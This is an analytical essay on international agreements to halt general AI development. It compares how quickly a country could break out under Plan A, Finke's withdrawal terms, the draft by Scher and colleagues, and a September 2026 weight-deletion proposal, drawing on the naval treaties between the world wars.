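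At the start, the pause holds even if each government thinks the other is probably cheating, but a year and a half later, even a 6 per cent perceived chance that the other is cheating is enough to end it. If a crisis, such as a confrontation over Taiwan, led one side to send the inspectors home, suspicion would rise and the chance of discovering a breakout would fall. If that chance fell below about 32 per cent, a country would gain from breaking out even if it were certain the other was honest.

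The race Schelling describes would be easier to start in AI than in his nuclear example. A developer could switch on a stored general model without metal workshops or missile crews that outsiders could see, and rivals could start racing because they mistook a large weather model for a general one.

The first weeks of an AI breakout would probably be less violent than those of nuclear rearmament. A rebuilt bomb could destroy a rival's plants the same day, which a restarted general model probably couldn't do. A state that restarted because of a false alarm could also stop again and show inspectors its records. So the reply to Schelling holds for AI as long as a breakout takes many months. If it takes a week, other states have no time to respond, so their own ability to restart doesn't deter anyone.

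Fear of a rival could trigger a breakout, but governments also leave agreements because of disputes over other issues or threats from countries outside the agreement. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It alleged American violations, but the two countries were also in conflict over Ukraine. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, partly to build defences against countries that had never signed it. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project succeeding against the risk of ending their agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

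### What piles up while nobody is building

How long a breakout would take depends on what had built up beforehand. An *overhang* is capacity that builds up unused during a period of restraint. Suppose a country's compute grows fivefold each year and it trains no general models for three years. Without the halt, it would have done three training runs, each five times the size of the last, with time after each to see what the new model could do. After the halt, its first run could be 125 times as large as its last one. If training methods had also become three times as efficient each year, that run would be equivalent to one about 3,400 times as large.

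The clearest numbers come from a dispute over Plan A, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Until the restart, most progress is meant to come from adding compute, while governments hold back software improvements.

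Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares adding compute while holding back general AI to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. The world would have about 100 times its starting compute by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve one another at an accelerating rate, about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion would be about 25 times as fast with the compute of 2033 and about 625 times as fast with that of 2040.

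In Gan's model, research speed grows only with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute makes research about three times faster. The table shows how much each assumption changes the length of a process that would have taken a year at the start.

| Compute compared with the start | Length if each tenfold increase gives 5 times the speed | Length if speed grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
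| 100 times | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 days |

Neither assumption is based on measurements at close to this scale. The shortest times are hard to believe because some experiments must finish before people or machines can design the next ones. But even the slower column leaves inspectors little time to act, and governments less.

Banned algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies can study new algorithms but have to publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could use all the banned ones at once. As the 2030s went on, more countries would also have enough compute to try a dash, so there would be more of them to watch.

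#### Arguments against worrying about an overhang

One reply is that the overhang comes from buying chips, which restraint doesn't require. A country that froze its compute would have almost no overhang except in ideas, and a halt on research would limit those. A state that built only narrow AI would probably buy fewer chips anyway, since competition over general models drives much of the buying now. Plan A has an overhang because its designers chose to keep adding chips. They did so partly because they think it is safer to get more capable AI from larger models whose written reasoning people can read than from cleverer methods that produce models nobody can follow.

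Another reply is that safety knowledge also accumulates. In Gan's scenario, each year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger of every later model to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. The chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent in an immediate race. It falls to 27 per cent after a mutual pause of 12 months, 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36 months, even though compute grows throughout.

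These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both, for example by defending the world against the other's system. If the other country instead carries on to the end alone, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent, hardly better than with no pause. The second is that the danger of training stronger models depends on how far capability rises, not how fast, so a jump completed in two weeks is as dangerous as the same jump spread over a year. That seems to understate the danger of a sudden dash, because people need time to notice that a system is misbehaving, however much they learned beforehand.

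Forethought also points out that the harm done by an overhang depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the pause. If an intelligence explosion would have a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone anyway, making it 100 times faster can't add much harm. If the risk is 10 per cent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, stockpiled compute could create a new danger. People who think AI is less dangerous therefore have more reason to worry about an overhang.

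### Why a dash would cut corners

A country in a hurry would gain little by taking chips away from safety research. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed uses half its compute to make models more capable and 5 per cent to make them safer. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so shifting that 5 per cent to capability work would speed it up by about 5 per cent and finish an 18-month programme only about two weeks sooner.

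A month of testing adds about 6 per cent to an 18-month programme, which most managers could accept, but it would triple the length of a two-week breakout. If a rival may finish during that month, or may bomb the data centre once it learns what is happening, developers will be tempted to skip the tests.

Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether a new model is safe. A state that had broken its promise couldn't invite outside experts to examine the model, and it would have reason to keep doubters off the project in case they told an inspector. That would leave the judgment to the people most committed to finishing the model.

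### Battleships, and the ships built to be changed

The naval treaties between the world wars are the best-known case of rivals who limited a weapon while keeping the shipyards and engineers to build it. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to stop building battleships for ten years, with narrow exceptions. Later battleships could weigh at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 16 inches. Scher and colleagues note that the parties declared their large warships and scrapped dozens of them. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the smaller warships of the United States, Britain and Japan.

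The halt in battleship building largely held for as long as the treaties did. The United States kept its fleet below the permitted size for years, mostly to save money. But the navies competed in the types of ship the treaties still allowed. In the 1920s they built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit, and some exceeded it. Britain found out that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was over the limit only when it came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

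Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers are closer to a breakout capacity. Japan declared them at 8,500 tons, well below their true weight, and armed them with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which the rules for light cruisers allowed. Their designers made the mountings large enough for 8-inch guns, which the navy installed from 1939, after the treaties had ended. Japan also built submarine support ships that it could turn into small aircraft carriers. A foreign observer who counted the ships and their guns would have found what Japan had declared but missed how quickly it could convert them.

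Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the treaty's limits ended two years later. Japan had already begun designing the *Yamato*, a battleship with 18-inch guns, and started building it in November 1937. The United States had started building the *North Carolina* eight days earlier. American designers had planned the ship for either 14-inch or 16-inch guns, so that they could switch to the larger ones if Japan refused the lower limit in a new treaty. Japan refused, and they switched. The *North Carolina* entered service in April 1941, eight months before the *Yamato*.

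Leaving the treaty gave Japan no head start in battleships, although it had prepared in secret and its ship was larger. The treaty required two years' notice and a battleship took about four years to build, so other countries had time to see this coming and respond. Schelling wanted a disarmed world to work the same way, so that a country would gain nothing from a short head start. An AI agreement would have to create that condition artificially, because a stored model takes only days to switch on.

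### Notice before leaving

Finke asks how an AI agreement should end, which most proposals leave vague. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have signed an agreement capping the compute used in any one training run, and recommends that it last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out what would make it safe to raise the cap. If the parties can't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave earlier with four months' notice.

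The four months are based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke considers an outsider that gets enough chips to match the signatories and starts building. The signatories need to be free to train larger models again before the outsider finishes its data centre. Four months is short compared with older treaties, since only about 28 per cent of 86 agreements in one survey had shorter notice periods. START, the 1991 treaty on nuclear arsenals, required six months' notice, though its successor New START required only three.

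A signatory that leaves is more dangerous than an outsider, because it already has its data centres. During the notice period it can't exceed the cap, but it can prepare data, repair its code and plan its first run. When the notice expires, it could start a run as large as its chips allow, or train a stored general model further. The notice is most useful to the members that gave up the least capacity, because one with chips and staff but no model would need more than four months to rebuild one, and the warning would come too late.

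It also does nothing against a cheat who never announces anything. Finke recognises that if the agreement has a fixed end date, developers who expect it to lapse will spend its last months getting ready, and the parties might have to tighten the limits to compensate.

Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could build frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington treaty, which nobody could lawfully leave before the end of 1936. But such a rule has limits, since Japan spent the treaty's last years preparing for the day it ended.

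### Pausing while the chips multiply

Plan A leaves the most breakout capacity of the main proposals. The two countries would jointly control chip production, trace the chips already sold, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could inspect. Companies would keep training general models, under a ceiling that the two countries would raise together. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, estimates that investigators could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If one side hid the remaining 1.5 per cent, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead with them.

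That figure covers secret sites only. A government that openly seized its own data centres would have far more compute, and the plan does not set a long breakout time for that case. It relies instead on the other side's ability to destroy the seized chips, which its designers call Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and Chinese data centres would be in Canada, within reach of American forces. The chips would also stop working unless the other side kept sending them an encrypted message.

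Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Suppose the United States broke the deal in 2040, when it had 35 per cent of the world's compute and China had 20 per cent. If China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's. Each side would then have only a protected reserve of chips, proportional to what it held before the deal, when the United States had 80 per cent and China had 8. China's compute would fall from more than half the American total to a tenth of it. China would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry on both sides, which by then would make up most of the economy. And the Americans could have copied their new model elsewhere before the first strike.

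The certainty of retaliation deters Russia and the United States from launching a nuclear attack on each other. Under an agreement to limit AI, it would also deter the country that should enforce the rules from striking a violator. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone had checked it.

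Plan A's schedule is also a difficulty. The plan sets a restart date on the expectation that any deal will eventually break down and that better chips and methods would in time let small groups build dangerous systems. Its pause lasts five years, far longer than cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, even when monitoring costs are halved. The plan would need even cheaper monitoring, or faster responses, to last until the restart.

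### Capping training and gathering the chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would remove more breakout capacity. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only approved methods. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into declared sites. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Existing models could keep running, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

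The limits work well against small groups, since a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years on 16 H100s. They work less well against a government that expels inspectors from its own sites. By the formula used for Grok 4, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and pass the limit on retraining an old model in about 40 minutes. Training a new model the size of Grok 4 would still take months, but retraining an old model would be quicker, and the draft leaves old models in place.

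Gathering the chips makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, disable, and Scher and colleagues count on that prospect to discourage a breakout. But a government that seized the sites would have its chips already collected and connected. The draft includes several ways to reduce that danger without scrapping any chips. Inspectors could limit the speed of the links between chips, so that the chips could run a finished model but not easily train a new one. Chips that nobody could monitor would stay switched off. The countries in charge could also cap yearly chip production, to stop anyone from stockpiling chips to use after leaving the agreement.

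Machines that make chips face stricter rules than the chips themselves. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a country that joined, built up a chip industry and then left could make its own chips for much longer.

Scher and colleagues don't say how many months a breakout should take. They accept that leaving the chips in place makes a breakout faster, but expect strong inspections and the will to enforce the rules to be enough. That depends on how quickly inspectors can prove a violation, since inspections that take a week are of little use if a breakout takes an afternoon.

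A state that builds only narrow AI could also use the draft's exceptions, which let activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles exceed the ban's limits with oversight. Training a large medical model would keep a team in practice and its code up to date. Removing these exceptions would take away some of the narrow AI that makes the agreement attractive.

### Working back from a breakout time

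Another approach chooses a breakout time first, then sets limits to achieve it, as the negotiators did with Iran. A proposal published in September 2026 calls for at least two to three years between the best permitted model and a dangerous one. It defines a dangerous model as one that can improve itself without people or help somebody carry out a biological attack. The target is long to allow for error. If an estimate of three years is three times too long, governments still have a year to react.

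A breakout time of three years would require giving up existing AI capabilities. According to the proposal, fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the present rate. It suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest recent models, so that everyone would have to start from the best open-weight models, which are six to eight months behind. On those figures, deletion would give a breakout time of 18 to 32 months. The true figure would probably be lower, because the people who built the deleted models would remember how they did it.

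The rest of the delay would have to come from cutting compute, and the cuts would have to be deep. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, doubling the breakout time through cuts alone requires removing three quarters of the chips. Stretching it from one year to three requires removing eight ninths.

The limits would also change. If someone published a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could order the destruction of the best permitted model. If someone released a stronger open model, the authority could reduce the compute each country may hold. These changes would address a weakness of fixed limits, which become less effective as methods improve. But a country that had kept every promise might have to destroy its best model because someone else had published a better training method.

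The most serious objection is that nobody can confirm the destruction, so a country that complied would lose its insurance against others that secretly kept a copy. Nobody knows how to measure a breakout time for AI to within a year either, and even estimates of Iran's nuclear breakout time differed by several months.

| Proposal | What it removes | Breakout time it aims at | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
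| Plan A, from the AI Futures Project | Secrecy about chips, and the freedom to go above a shared ceiling | Over a decade for a hidden project; none for open seizure, which it answers with strikes | Growing compute makes a dash very fast, and governments may not carry out the strikes |
| Finke | Large training runs, and the right to leave without warning | Four months' warning, not a breakout time | Leavers already own data centres, and cheats give no notice |
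| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, new methods and unmonitored clusters | No figure | The chips and old models remain, so an open breakout could be quick |
| September 2026 proposal | The best weights and many of the chips | Two to three years | Nobody can prove that a country deleted its weights |

### What a longer breakout time costs a hedger

Each of these limits slows the country it binds as well as its rival. If a leader deletes its model and needs seven more months to restart, it has seven fewer months to respond, unless the same limit also delays the rival.

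A limit that slows both countries equally may still make the hedge work better. Suppose each needs 24 months to build general AI and would discover the other's breakout after three. The country that kept its promise starts only three months late, which leaves it time to recover. If each needs one month, the country that cheats finishes two months before the other finds out. Longer breakout times are therefore better for two rivals under reliable inspection, even though neither could then build general AI quickly in an emergency.

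Limits that slow a breakout are a problem when others aren't bound by them. Suppose a hidden project needs 18 months to build general AI and inspectors find it after six. A country with a stored model could resume work within weeks, most of a year before the hidden project was due to finish. A country that needed two years to break out would finish a year after the hidden project, so it would have to stop the project by sanctions, sabotage or force.

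Scrapping declared chips also makes hidden ones more important. If one side hides 1.5 per cent of the world's chips while the rest stay in use, the hidden project has about 12 per cent of the research speed of all the declared sites combined, again using Gan's square root. If the parties scrap nine tenths of the declared chips, that figure rises to 39 per cent, and a cheat that could safely have been ignored becomes a serious competitor.

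A government that wants to keep the means to build general AI as insurance will prefer limits that leave models and chips intact, but it must then rely on detecting a breakout within days. A government that accepts limits under which a breakout would take years gives up most of that insurance and relies on other countries to help it stop a cheat. Forethought argues for freezing compute first and letting software improve slowly, because a country that has been too cautious can buy more chips later, which is easier than persuading owners to destroy chips they already have.
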